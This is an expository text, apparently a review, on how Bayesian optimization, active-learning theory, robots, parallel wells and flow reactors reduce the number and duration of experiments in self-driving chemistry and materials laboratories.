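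In a simulated search for alloys, *A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign (Bayesian Risk-aware Alloy discoVery and Exploration)* (2026) reports that weighting candidates by their estimated chance of being feasible reduced wasted evaluations about fivefold compared with ignoring feasibility. That chance is hard to estimate from a handful of results, though, and an overly cautious search can miss the best conditions when they lie next to ones that fail.

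A failed synthesis still carries information. If the software discards it, the search may propose nearly the same recipe again. One simple method is to assign the failure the worst value measured so far. Wakabayashi used this method to grow films of the magnetic oxide SrRuO₃, and found a film of record electrical quality for its type in 35 growth runs. But if a run fails because an instrument broke, the failure gives no information about the material, and recording it as a bad result would steer the search away from conditions that may be excellent.

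### Batches and pending results

When a laboratory runs several experiments at once, the candidates with the highest individual scores may be too similar to make a good batch. In the temperature example, the top two at the start are 90 °C and 100 °C, and their results would largely repeat each other. Some batch methods score the whole group together, while others lower the scores of candidates close to ones already in the batch. Thompson sampling instead draws several plausible yield curves from the GP and takes the best temperature on each curve.

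Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets (2026), in *tidyHEBO*, measured how batching experiments affects the search on simulated tasks. Over the whole search, they added up the gap between the best result found so far and the best possible one. Compared with choosing one experiment at a time, the typical total was 9% larger with batches of up to two, 10% larger with up to four and 34% larger with up to sixteen. Moderate batches therefore seemed worthwhile for their optimizer, since they saved many rounds with only a small loss in performance.

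Equipment also limits which experiments can run together. The heating system that Sin and colleagues used allowed at most four temperatures per batch, and they restricted each batch to two for convenience. Their software first picked the most promising temperatures, then filled the plate with recipes at those temperatures. They also had to avoid a popular multi-objective score because its computing time and memory grow exponentially with batch size.

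In many laboratories, experiments finish at different times. Waiting for the slowest leaves robots idle, so the software has to choose the next experiment while some results are still pending. If it ignores the pending experiments, it may choose almost the same experiment again. One remedy is to fill in the missing results with plausible values drawn from the GP and average each candidate experiment's score over several such draws.

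Wen, Zeitler and Rupnow (2023), in *Search Strategies for Self-driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments*, simulated searches that choose new experiments before earlier results arrive, using a model built from 177 real experiments on conductive coatings. The more results were pending, the more experiments the search needed to reach the best coating. The strategies they compared performed about equally well, and all beat random choice. *Standard Acquisition Is Sufficient for Asynchronous Bayesian Optimization* (2026) argues that ordinary acquisition functions are enough. Overlapping experiments may still be worthwhile because more of them finish in the same time. In Wen and colleagues' example of a four-stage laboratory that works like a conveyor belt, nine experiments can finish in the time that three would take one after another.

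### When the kernel is wrong

All of these methods use the kernel to measure how similar experiments are. In the temperature example, the software stopped favoring 100 °C because, with a length scale of 20 °C, the result at 90 °C was enough to predict the result at 100 °C well. If the true length scale were 5 °C, the correlation between the two results would be 0.14 instead of 0.88, and the model would greatly underestimate the uncertainty in its prediction.

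A common mistake is to use one length scale for all variables, even though acidity may affect a reaction strongly and stirring speed hardly at all. Fitting a separate length scale for each variable usually helps, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka cite a benchmark on several materials in which it improved the search. However, the software must then estimate more numbers from the same few results.

Physical knowledge can help where data are scarce. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a search for a nickel–titanium alloy that changes shape at the highest possible temperature. Heat treatment changes this alloy through diffusion, so they measured the similarity between treatments by the square root of the time and the inverse of the temperature. Averaged over 50 runs, the search came close to the theoretical maximum within about 15 iterations, while ordinary BO had not reached it after 30. But a physical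 rule that holds in only part of the search space can make the model's predictions elsewhere wrong, even when their estimated uncertainty is low.

Abrupt changes are harder to model because the radial basis function assumes that results vary equally smoothly everywhere, whereas a material may change completely at a phase boundary. Zhukov and colleagues stretch and compress the scales of the inputs and results so that a smooth model fits better. Their method had the best average rank on 19 simulated tasks. Such transformations work well when a yield changes faster at one end of the range than at the other, but a sudden jump may need a separate model for each side. Materials scientists have little experience with that approach so far.

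The search can also get stuck near an early success. To prevent this, the algorithm can draw the prior mean at random between the worst and best results so far before choosing each experiment. A high draw makes unexplored regions look promising, so the search moves there. With this method, researchers obtained high-quality films of strontium titanate after 44 growth runs.

### Too many variables

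A typical materials problem has 5 to 15 variables, according to *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026). *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that a simple implementation of Bayesian optimization can do worse than random search when there are more than ten variables.

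Part of the reason is that small differences in many variables add up to a large distance between experiments. If every variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the length scale is set to 1, two randomly chosen experiments have a typical correlation of about 0.6 with six variables, but less than 0.01 with 60. With 60 variables, each result is therefore almost useless for predicting the others. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) traces many failures to the software's starting values for the length scales. When these values are poor, the fitting procedure gets almost no signal about which way to adjust them.

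Increasing the length scale with the square root of the number of variables fixes this. It keeps typical correlations about the same and makes standard BO competitive on problems with thousands of variables. Doumont and colleagues replaced the flexible GP with a linear model. The plain linear model performed badly because it always sends the search to the edge of the allowed range. After they mapped the search space onto a sphere, which has no edges, the model matched the best methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 variables.

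Doumont and colleagues don't fully understand why such a crude model does so well. They also consider it nearly impossible to find the true optimum with only about as many experiments as variables, so "competitive" here means finding good results. The number of evaluations is also large by laboratory standards. Earlier successes on these problems took about 1,000, and some of Doumont and colleagues' molecular tasks used more than 20,000. A chemist who can run only 60 experiments would usually do better to drop variables that are unlikely to matter. In simulations by Wen and colleagues, adding variables hurt the search more than adding delay did.

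However, a search is not always hard just because each reaction is described by many numbers. Sin and colleagues tested their software on reactions described by up to 530 numbers each. Most of those numbers described the chosen chemicals and could not vary independently, so the software was choosing from a finite list of recipes.

### Narrow peaks

Suppose the yield in the temperature example jumped to 95% between 104 and 106 °C. Measurements at 100 and 110 °C would not reveal the jump, and a smooth model would rule it out. Zhukov and colleagues tested this kind of problem in a simulated search for extremely rare materials that get thicker when stretched. A standard GP with a version of EI did no better than random search. Their own method did much better, about as well as algorithms designed to find narrow peaks.

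Knowledge of the apparatus can also make a hidden peak easier to find. *Domain Knowledge Guided Bayesian Optimization For Autonomous Alignment Of Complex Scientific Instruments* (2026) describes a search for the settings that give a beam its highest intensity. Standard BO settled on a large region of mediocre settings and never found the peak. The researchers knew that the peak had to lie among the settings that also position the beam correctly, so they changed the coordinates to make those settings easy to find. The search found the peak reliably only when they also forced the software to keep exploring.

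These remedies need some clue about where to look. *BEACON* (2024) points out that GP-guided methods cannot guarantee finding a very small region if the initial data give no sign of it. The laboratory then needs either outside knowledge or enough experiments to cover the space finely, which would mean running most of the experiments BO was supposed to save.

### Answers outside the search space

BO can only find what the search space contains. In the temperature example, the software would never discover that the reaction gives 90% at 150 °C, or that a different catalyst would work better at every temperature. As the search goes on, EI falls toward zero across the allowed range whether the laboratory has found an excellent recipe or used up a poor set of options. A best result at the edge of the range is one sign that better results may lie outside it.

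Each variable added to the search space makes the search harder, and each added solvent multiplies the number of recipes. Some researchers therefore shrink the space. *Active Learning Guided Design Space Refinement for Scalable Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes software that first discards unpromising regions and then runs Bayesian optimization on the rest. It reports trade-offs of competitive quality from the smaller space. But if the early data are misleading, the software can discard the region that contains the best answer.

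Chemists can instead revise the search space as they learn. *Frugal Sampling Strategies for Navigating Complex Reaction Spaces* describes a campaign in which the first batch that BO selected included a reaction with a 98% yield. The chemists then wanted cheaper recipes, so they changed the catalyst range from 2–4% to 0.5–2% and lowered the minimum amount of base. The original ranges had excluded the cheapest recipes.

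Software has begun to detect this problem as well. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) combined BO with a language model that supervises the campaign. In one test, the system mixed liquids to reach a contact angle (the angle at which a droplet meets a surface) of 65°, to within one degree. The search lowered the angle from 71.4° to 67.8° and then stalled. The system concluded that the available reagents probably could not reach the target and recommended changing the formulation.

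## How few experiments and rounds can be enough

A better algorithm can choose better experiments, but it can learn only what the results show. For several kinds of search, mathematicians have proved the minimum number of experiments any method needs, no matter how long it computes before choosing each one. This minimum depends mostly on how the candidates are related.

### The counting bound

A series of *k* yes-or-no tests has at most 2^*k* possible sequences of results. To tell *N* possibilities apart, the laboratory needs a different sequence for each, so in the worst case it needs at least log₂ *N* tests. The minimum is four tests for the 16 temperatures in the earlier example, which halving achieves, and 20 tests for a million possibilities.

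Measurements with more distinguishable outcomes lower the bound. If an instrument can reliably distinguish ten levels of a signal, six measurements may be enough to tell a million possibilities apart. But a laboratory gets near the bound only if it can find tests that split the remaining possibilities evenly, and often no such test exists.

### Several tests in each round

Halving uses the fewest tests, but each test has to wait for the previous result. A laboratory with three ovens can heat samples to temperatures 4, 8 and 12 at once, which leaves four candidates whatever the results. Three more tests in a second round identify the right one. With 15 ovens, the laboratory can test temperatures 1 to 15 at the same time and finish in one round.

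| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time at 18 hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 72 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 36 hours |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 18 hours |

Extra ovens therefore save time but use more samples. On an ordered scale like this one, *b* tests per round split the remaining candidates into *b* + 1 groups, so a search among *N* candidates takes log *N* / log(*b* + 1) rounds, rounded up. The returns diminish quickly, and any number of ovens from 3 to 14 gives two rounds. With a million candidates, running three tests per round instead of one cuts the search from 20 rounds to ten, but finishing in two rounds takes 999 tests per round. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010) uses the same kind of problem to prove that choosing every test in advance can require exponentially more tests than adapting to the results.

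How many extra experiments parallel work requires also depends on what the laboratory can test. Suppose exactly one of 16 compounds is active, and a chemist can mix several in one well without their interfering. The chemist numbers the compounds from 0 to 15 in binary, assigns each of four wells to one binary digit, and adds each compound to the wells where its number has a 1. The four results, read as binary digits, give the number of the active compound. This takes four tests in one round, because every well contains half of the compounds. The ovens can't be used this way, because heating a sample only shows whether the change happens at or below that temperature.

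### Noisy results

Real tests are sometimes wrong. If a yes-or-no test gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, independently each time, it provides at most 1 − H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) is the entropy of an event with probability *p*. For an error rate of 10%, this limit is about 0.53 bits per test. Getting the 4 bits needed in the temperature example therefore takes at least 7.5 tests on average, nearly twice as many as without noise.

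No finite number of such tests gives complete certainty, so the laboratory has to decide what chance of a wrong answer to accept. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that, when there are many candidates, allowing a 5% chance of a wrong answer lowers the minimum average number of tests by only about 5%.

A simple method is to repeat each test until the same answer has come up three times. In the example, this takes about 13 tests on average and picks the wrong temperature about 3% of the time. But repeating a test immediately often provides less information than testing at another temperature. If a test at temperature 8 shows a change, the probability that the material changes at or below 8 rises to 90%. Repeating that test would then gain 0.21 bits on average, while testing at temperature 4 would gain 0.53.

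A better rule is to test near the median of the posterior, the point with half the probability on each side. If an early answer was wrong, later results gradually move the median back toward the true value. The rule comes from communication engineering. According to *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015), Horstein analyzed it as a way to send a number over a noisy line when the sender can see what arrives.

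Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, built a practical algorithm around this rule. In a test with a billion candidates, it used 2.3 times fewer samples than repetition. They also examined two older algorithms with better theoretical guarantees than repetition. By their estimate, the better of the two would need fewer samples than repetition only if the number of candidates had about 100 billion digits. Such guarantees usually describe how the number of samples grows with the number of candidates and ignore constant factors, which can matter more than the growth rate in laboratory-sized searches.

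Measurements are often noisiest near the value being sought. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the dose that kills half of a group of animals. Near that dose, whether any one animal dies is close to a coin toss. Their algorithm accepts any answer close enough to the exact threshold. The bounds also assume that errors are independent. If a thermometer always reads 10 °C too high, repeating the measurement with it won't reveal the error.

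### Candidates with nothing in common

Halving works because one result rules out many temperatures. Suppose instead that exactly one of 10,000 catalysts works, and that a failure reveals nothing about which of the others it is. The working catalyst is equally likely to be anywhere in the testing order, so finding it takes about 5,000 tests on average, whatever order the chemist chooses.

The counting bound for 10,000 possibilities is 14 tests, but it isn't useful here. Any one catalyst is almost certain to fail, so testing it has an expected information gain of only about 0.0015 bits, and the chemist has no better test to run. More computation wouldn't help because all the untested catalysts look the same.

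Such a search is ideal for parallel equipment, though, because the results don't affect the next choice. With 96-well plates, the average search takes about 53 rounds and wastes at most part of the last plate.

The number of tests needed also depends on the chemist's standard. If 100 of the 10,000 catalysts would be good enough, testing at random finds one after about 99 tests on average. The average would be almost the same for a library of a million with 10,000 good ones. Finding a result in the top 1% therefore takes fairly few tests even without any structure to exploit, but finding the single best result takes many more.

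### Learning where a boundary lies

Some laboratories want a map of the candidates, such as which alloys form a glass, instead of a single best candidate. This is a typical use of active learning, in which the learning method chooses which data to collect next. A label is a test result that puts a candidate in one of two classes. Theorists relate the number of labels needed to the error ε (epsilon), the share of candidates that the finished map misclassifies.

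Dasgupta analyzed the case without noise in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. To locate a single threshold on a line with an error of ε, a learner that labels random candidates needs on the order of 1/ε labels, while one that uses each label to halve the range that could contain the threshold needs on the order of log(1/ε). Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes roughly ten times as many labels with random candidates, but only three or four more labels with halving.

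A small change to the problem can remove this advantage. Suppose a process works only between two unknown temperatures. If this window covers a fifth of the range, random tests hit it after five attempts on average, and halving then finds each edge to within 0.1% of the range in at most ten tests. If the window covers a thousandth of the range, hitting it takes about 1,000 random tests on average, and halving can't start until then. Dasgupta proved that, to reach an error of ε, any method needs on the order of 1/ε tests when the window is narrow, but far fewer are enough when it is wide.

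*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) reports that Hanneke and Yang found the exact condition for the large saving in 2015. A noise-free learner that picks from a fixed pool of candidates can succeed with on the order of log(1/ε) labels only if a quantity called the "star number" is finite. The star number is the size of the largest set of candidates in which, starting from one possible map, any single candidate could change class while the rest of the set stayed the same. For a threshold it is two, because only the candidates on either side of the threshold can change alone. For windows it has no limit, because if nothing has worked so far, any one candidate might be the only one that does.

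Wang and Dughmi studied what changes when the learner can design its own tests. Suppose a straight boundary divides a two-dimensional map of compositions, and a library's samples all lie along a curve. The boundary can separate any one sample from the rest, so finding that sample can mean testing nearly the whole library. A laboratory that can make new samples can test points away from the curve and locate the boundary by a kind of halving, which reduces the number of labels from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε). Narrow windows on a line remain hard to find even when the laboratory can make new samples. A laboratory that makes its own samples may learn much faster than one that screens a fixed library, if it can make the samples the algorithm selects.

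### When noise or a wrong model removes the saving

Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, examined what happens to this saving under less favorable conditions. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) summarize the results in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*. The saving remains if every test is clearly more likely to be right than wrong and the true boundary belongs to the family of boundaries the learner considers. With arbitrary noise, any learner that chooses its data may need on the order of 1/ε² labels, the same order as one that doesn't.

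If a recipe succeeds either 49% or 51% of the time, finding out which with 95% confidence takes nearly 7,000 repetitions. Choosing experiments cleverly cannot reduce that number, because the laboratory has only one experiment to repeat.

Kääriäinen's other negative result is that, even without noise, the number of experiments needed can again be on the order of 1/ε² if the true boundary is outside the family of boundaries the learner considers. For example, a chemist who assumes a single threshold when the process has a window can lose the saving in experiments.

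Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy propose letting the learner answer "don't know" for some candidates, at a penalty slightly smaller than the average penalty for a random guess. This restores the exponential saving in tests wherever the noise-free version of the problem has one, even if the model is wrong. A laboratory would mark a gray zone on its map where the results are too mixed to call, instead of running thousands of tests there.

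Most laboratory problems probably fall between these extremes. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak studied thresholds where results become less reliable as tests get closer to the threshold. In the case they consider most likely in practice, the chance of a positive result rises steadily through 50% at the threshold. After *n* tests, the excess error falls as 1/*n* with adaptive choice and as 1/*n*^(2/3) when all tests are chosen in advance. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about 10 times as many tests with adaptive choice and about 32 times as many without it. The advantage of adaptive choice shrinks as the curve gets flatter near the threshold.

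Their formula for several variables shows how many tests mapping can require. With six variables and the least smooth boundary they allow, a tenfold improvement takes about 3,200 times as many tests if they are chosen adaptively, and 10,000 times as many if they are not. Adapting reduces the number by a factor of about three, but few laboratories could run that many tests either way.

Adaptive choice always keeps some advantage under noise when the learner is trying to match the best rule in a fixed family. Hanneke proved this in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, after the question of whether the advantage always survives noise had been open for about 20 years. The main term in the number of labels needed is the one for non-adaptive choice multiplied by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate, so the advantage is greatest when the family contains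 a nearly correct rule. However, *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) proves that adaptive choice offers no gain under one common noise condition when the learner assumes no such family and the candidates are spread almost evenly.

### Searching for the highest yield

Theorists of Bayesian optimization usually study regret, the gap between the highest possible yield and the yield of the experiment the laboratory ran. Total regret is the sum of these gaps over *T* experiments. If it grows more slowly than *T*, the average gap shrinks toward zero.

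The guarantees depend on γ_T (gamma), the largest amount by which *T* measurements could reduce uncertainty about the yield curve. For a very smooth curve, γ_T grows slowly because a few measurements determine most of the curve. Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, report that classic methods, including the upper confidence bound rule that Srinivas and colleagues studied in 2010, keep total regret to about √T × γ_T. For rougher curves with many variables, this bound can grow faster than *T*. It then guarantees nothing, although the method may still work. Newer algorithms achieve about √(T × γ_T). Lower bounds that Scarlett and colleagues proved in 2017 nearly match this for two common kernels, so there is little room for improvement in the worst case.

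A related bound gives the number of experiments needed to get within ε of the highest yield. For the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher curves than the radial basis function, it is:

**T ≥ constant × (1/ε)^(2 + d/ν)**

Here *d* is the number of variables and ν (nu) measures how smooth the curve is. With ν = 2.5, a common choice, halving the permitted gap multiplies the minimum by about seven for two variables and by 64 for ten. The 2 in the exponent comes from noise, since halving the error of an average takes four times as many measurements. The *d*/ν comes from the size of the space where the peak could be. For the radial basis function, the minimum grows much more slowly, roughly as 1/ε² times a power of log(1/ε).

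These bounds apply to the hardest curve that meets the smoothness condition, and they assume noisy measurements. Real yield curves may be much easier. Because the constant is unknown, the formula also cannot predict whether a particular campaign needs 40 experiments or 400.

### How few rounds are nearly enough

Li and Scarlett's main question was how many rounds a search needs if each can contain many experiments. Their method works as follows:

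1. Fill a batch by repeatedly adding the candidate with the greatest uncertainty. This requires no results, because the uncertainty of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel depends only on where the measurements are.
2. Run the whole batch and fit the model to its results.
3. Discard every candidate whose highest plausible yield is below the lowest plausible yield of some other candidate.
4. Fill a larger batch from the remaining candidates and repeat.

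In a search of *T* experiments, the first batch has size √*T*, and the size of each later batch is the square root of the product of *T* and the previous batch's size. A search of 60 experiments would use batches of 8, 22 and the remaining 30. A thousand experiments take four rounds, and a million take at most six. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total regret has the same order as that of the best methods that choose one experiment at a time.

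If the equipment could handle 30 samples at once, the invented campaign of 60 experiments would take three rounds of 18 hours, or just over two days instead of 45. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the best yield would be as high, because it leaves out constant factors.

Li and Scarlett also calculated how much regret grows with even fewer rounds. With a thousand experiments and the radial basis function, their formula gives about 3.2 times as much regret for two rounds as for an unlimited number, ignoring constants and logarithms. Three rounds give 1.6 times as much and four give 1.3 times, so most of the benefit of adapting comes from the first few chances to adapt. Li and Scarlett proved that no method with batch sizes fixed in advance can do much better.

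In simulations on two artificial functions, the method that chose one experiment at a time had the lowest total regret. Batches of equal size did much worse than batches that grew each round, because a large first batch tests many poor conditions. Total regret counts every mediocre experiment as a loss, so these differences matter less to a chemist who only wants one good recipe at the end.

A few rounds are nearly enough here partly because the measurements are noisy. A noisy search needs many measurements in any case, and the laboratory can take most of them in parallel. Noise-free halving needs so few tests that there is little to run in parallel, which helps explain why finishing the search among a million ordered candidates in two rounds took 1,998 tests instead of 20.

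*Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) shows that few rounds can also be enough for problems with diminishing returns, where an experiment adds less the more the laboratory already knows. If there are *n* possible actions and the best one-at-a-time policy carries out *k* of them, a batch policy can achieve nearly 63% of that policy's value using on the order of log *n* × log *k* rounds.

### Finding many hits at once

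In early drug discovery, the goal is often to find as many active compounds as possible with a fixed number of tests, *T*. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, proved that in the worst case, choosing compounds one at a time finds at least on the order of *b* / log *T* times as many active ones as choosing them *b* at a time.

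The proof uses an artificial problem in which each result shows where to test next, leading eventually to a large group of hits. A search that tests one compound at a time can use each result to choose the next compound. A search in batches has to choose a whole batch before any of its results are available, so it wastes most of its tests.

The loss was much smaller on real drug data. Jiang and colleagues simulated searches by looking up known results for ten biological targets, each with about 100,000 presumed inactive compounds and few active ones. Each search started from one known active compound and was limited to 500 tests.

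| Compounds per round | Rounds | Average hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 295 |
| 5 | 100 | 301 |
| 50 | 10 | 281 |
| 100 | 5 | 264 |

When the number of rounds was cut from 500 to five, the policy that plans ahead found about 11% fewer hits. A simpler policy that always chose the compounds most likely to be active found 23% fewer, dropping from 270 to 208. The first policy accounts for how each batch would improve the choice of later compounds, so it explores more at first. Planning ahead therefore made more difference when there were fewer chances to adapt.

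Fewer than 1.5% of the compounds were active, so 500 random tests would have found no more than about eight hits. Nearly all of the improvement over random testing comes from the fact that similar molecules often have similar effects. Whether the tests were run in 500 rounds or five mattered far less.

More computation could still help in this kind of search. Jiang and colleagues proved that no policy that runs in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) can guarantee finding any fixed fraction, however small, of the hits that the ideal policy would find. The ideal policy considers every possible sequence of batches and results, which is too many to calculate. The proof again relies on an artificial problem, so it doesn't show how many more hits a faster computer would find among real molecules.

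### What prior knowledge can add

All of these savings depend on links between candidates, such as the order of temperatures or the similarity of molecules. These links may be known beforehand or learned from the results, but learning them also takes experiments.

Prior knowledge about where the answer lies helps most when such links are missing. Suppose a model ranks the 10,000 unrelated catalysts and has a 90% chance of placing the best one in its top 100. Testing in ranked order takes about 550 tests on average instead of 5,000. Nearly all of that average comes from the one case in ten where the best catalyst is outside the top 100.

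For the 16 temperatures, a similar forecast adds little, because halving already needs only four tests. If a simulation narrows the change to four temperatures and is right 80% of the time, the uncertainty falls from 4 bits to about 3, which saves at most about one test on average.

Computation can produce such forecasts by working out what known facts imply. It cannot settle a question that those facts leave open, and it can make a mistaken assumption look precise. It is therefore safer to use a forecast to decide which catalysts to test first than to rule any out. If the best catalyst is outside the predicted top 100, a chemist who tests those 100 first loses at most 100 tests, while one who discards the other 9,900 will never find it.

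Even a correct forecast needs checking by experiment. In the temperature example, confirming that the material changes at temperature 8 takes two noise-free tests, one showing no change at 7 and one showing a change at 8. Confirming that a catalyst works takes only one. But if several catalysts may work and their performances are unrelated, proving that one is the best of 10,000 requires testing all of them.

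## How robots, parallel wells and flow reactors shorten each round

A laboratory that chooses its experiments well needs to run fewer of them, but each round still takes as long as its physical steps. Engineers can save time on those steps in several ways, each affecting a different part of the round.

| Method | What it shortens | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended operation | Waits for a person to start the next step | The steps themselves |
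| Faster handling | Preparing and moving samples | Reaction and measurement |
| Parallel wells | Average time per experiment | Length of the reaction |
| Miniaturization | Mixing, heating and cooling | Reactions that are slow for chemical reasons |
| Continuous flow | Loading, emptying and cleaning | Time the ingredients need to react |
| Inline measurement | Carrying samples to an instrument, and often the measurement itself | Reaction |

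### Working through the night

The invented campaign of 60 rounds took 45 days because the laboratory ran day and night. If the laboratory depends on a technician who works from 9 to 5 on weekdays, the 12-hour reaction can still run overnight, but the product waits until morning, or until Monday if the reaction finishes on a Saturday. At five rounds a week, the search takes 12 weeks.

Unattended operation therefore makes this campaign about 1.9 times faster. It helps more when the reaction is short. With a one-hour reaction, the technician would complete fewer than six rounds a week, while a laboratory running around the clock would complete 24.

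### The mobile robotic chemist

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) described an early system that worked through the night. At the University of Liverpool, the researchers mounted a robot arm on a wheeled base and had it carry vials between eight stations in an ordinary laboratory. They wanted to find mixtures that produce more hydrogen from water under light. Chemistry World reported that the robot performed 688 reactions in eight days and could find its way around in complete darkness.

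Laser scanners brought the base to within 10 mm of its target, but placing a vial required precision better than 0.5 mm. So at each station, the arm touched a fixed cube at six points, which located the station to within 0.12 mm.

The robot handled samples in batches of 16, and the stations worked on different batches at the same time. Preparing and illuminating a batch took 184 minutes, and measuring the hydrogen with a gas chromatograph took another 232. Each batch therefore needed about seven hours, but the laboratory could finish one every 232 minutes, or 6.2 a day. A faster arm would hardly have raised this rate, because the chromatograph was the bottleneck. Because the batches overlap, the software must choose some experiments while earlier results are still pending.

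Burger and colleagues estimate that 1,000 such experiments would take 700 days by hand and 12 days with their older semi-automated method. They describe the mobile robot as 500 to 1,000 times faster than manual work, but this counts only the researcher's time, which falls to half a day of setup. At 6.2 batches a day, the experiments themselves take about ten days. In elapsed time, the robot is about 70 times faster than manual work and only slightly faster than the semi-automated method. It also runs batches of 16 rather than the semi-automated method's 100, which gives the software more chances to learn from results.

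### Parallel wells

A plate with many small wells increases the number of experiments in a batch, *b*, without making any of them faster. The drug company Recursion uses plates with 1,536 wells and can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, used a 96-well plate to make quantum dots, tiny crystals whose size determines the color they glow. The plate spent eight hours at 60 °C, whereas running the 96 reactions one after another would have taken 32 days. However, all the wells shared one temperature, so the researchers could compare acidity levels and ingredient ratios but not temperatures.

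### When smaller is faster

Making an experiment smaller can shorten the reaction step if the slow part is diffusion, the random motion that spreads molecules or heat through a material. The time this takes grows with the square of the distance:

**t ≈ L² / 2D**

Here *L* is the distance and *D* is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly the molecules or heat spread. If the distance is halved, diffusion takes a quarter of the time. The times below are for still water, with typical values of *D* for a small dissolved molecule and for heat.

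| Distance | Dissolved molecule | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 14 hours | 6 minutes |
| 1 mm | 8 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 0.1 mm | 5 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

Without stirring, a flask would take 14 hours to mix by diffusion. Stirring folds the liquid into thin layers, so molecules have only a short way to diffuse. Small channels keep the distances short without a stirrer. *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*, a master's thesis (Alsaiari, 2025), notes that they also have a large surface area for their volume, so heat enters and leaves quickly.

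Shrinking a reaction does not speed it up when the ingredients are already well mixed and at the right temperature but react slowly. If half of the remaining starting material reacts every four hours, using up 90% of it takes 13.3 hours, whether the mixture fills a one-liter flask or a droplet. When Bai and colleagues made quantum dots in small wells, for example, the glow in the brightest well was still growing stronger after eight hours. A higher temperature or a better catalyst would speed up the reaction, but it could also change the product.

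### Continuous flow and inline measurement

In a flow reactor, pumps push the ingredients through a heated or illuminated tube, and an instrument at the far end can measure the product as it passes. Nobody has to empty and wash a flask or carry a sample to the instrument.

*AI and Robotics Are Speeding Up Discovery* (Squires, 2026) describes a flow system of this kind at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, where researchers cut the time for a spectroscopic measurement from 60–90 minutes to 0.1–0.3 seconds. Squires calls this a roughly 1,000-fold reduction, although the figures imply at least 12,000-fold. The difference hardly affects the length of a campaign, because either way the saving is at most 90 minutes per measurement. In the invented campaign, instant measurement would shorten an 18-hour round by one hour. If the other steps took only ten minutes in all,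 it would eliminate most of the round.

Some inline measurements are still slow. Bai and colleagues also ran a flow reactor in which the ingredients spent 5 to 15 minutes. A small nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer at the end took 64 scans at 20-second intervals, so each measurement lasted more than 21 minutes, longer than the reaction.

### Measuring while the conditions change

Flow reactors have their own delay, because after the software changes a setting, the tube still holds liquid made under the old one, so the laboratory normally waits until the output is steady. In AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs* (2025), Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University says that a ten-minute reaction used to mean waiting 20 to 30 minutes for one measurement.

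Abolhasani's group found a way to use this waiting time. Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, tested it on quantum dots made of cadmium selenide. Their method, called a dynamic-flow experiment, works as follows:

1. Pump the ingredients quickly, so that they spend one minute in the reactor, until the output is steady.
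2. Slow the pumps gradually. Each portion of liquid then spends slightly longer in the reactor than the one before it.
3. Measure the dots continuously as they come out. NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) gives a rate of one reading every half second.
4. Calculate how long each portion spent in the reactor, and treat its reading as the result of an ordinary experiment of that length.

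The calculation in step 4 starts from the reactor's volume divided by the flow rate, which is the time a portion would spend inside if the flow stayed constant. The pumps slow down so that this time rises steadily as τ₀ + α*t*. A portion that both enters and leaves during the slowdown, and leaves at time *t*, has then spent the following time inside:

**τ = (1 − e^(−α)) × (t + τ₀/α)**

In the experiments, τ₀ was one minute and α was 0.6. A portion that left ten minutes into the slowdown had therefore spent about 5.3 minutes in the reactor. A further correction allows for the tube between the reactor and the instrument.

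The method fails if neighboring portions mix, because each reading then covers a range of reaction times. The group therefore used a coiled tube with sharp bends, whose shape makes the liquid circulate across the tube instead of spreading along its length. A dye test confirmed that the portions stayed almost separate.

One 20-minute run covered every reaction time from 1 to 8.5 minutes. Measuring a single point in the middle of that range the ordinary way would take about 18.6 minutes. In 21 comparisons, the wavelength of the emitted light typically differed by 4.1 nanometers between the two methods, less than 5% of the range of wavelengths explored.

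The size of the saving depends on how many points the laboratory needs. Sixteen ordinary measurements, at half-minute steps from 1 to 8.5 minutes, would take about 304 minutes. The dynamic run takes 23 minutes, including the time to reach a steady start. This fits the group's claim of a more than tenfold saving in time and materials. If three well-spaced ordinary measurements were enough to draw the curve, they would take 57 minutes, and the saving would be only about 2.5-fold.

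Counting data points makes the method look even better, but overstates its advantage. An abstract for the April meeting of the Materials Research Society, MRS (2025), put the gain in data throughput at more than 100-fold. Alsaiari calculates that 15 dynamic runs give at least 720 data points, while 15 ordinary experiments give 15. Those 720 points are worth much less than 720 separately chosen experiments, because neighboring points are nearly repeats of each other and the full set covers only 15 combinations of temperatures and ingredients.

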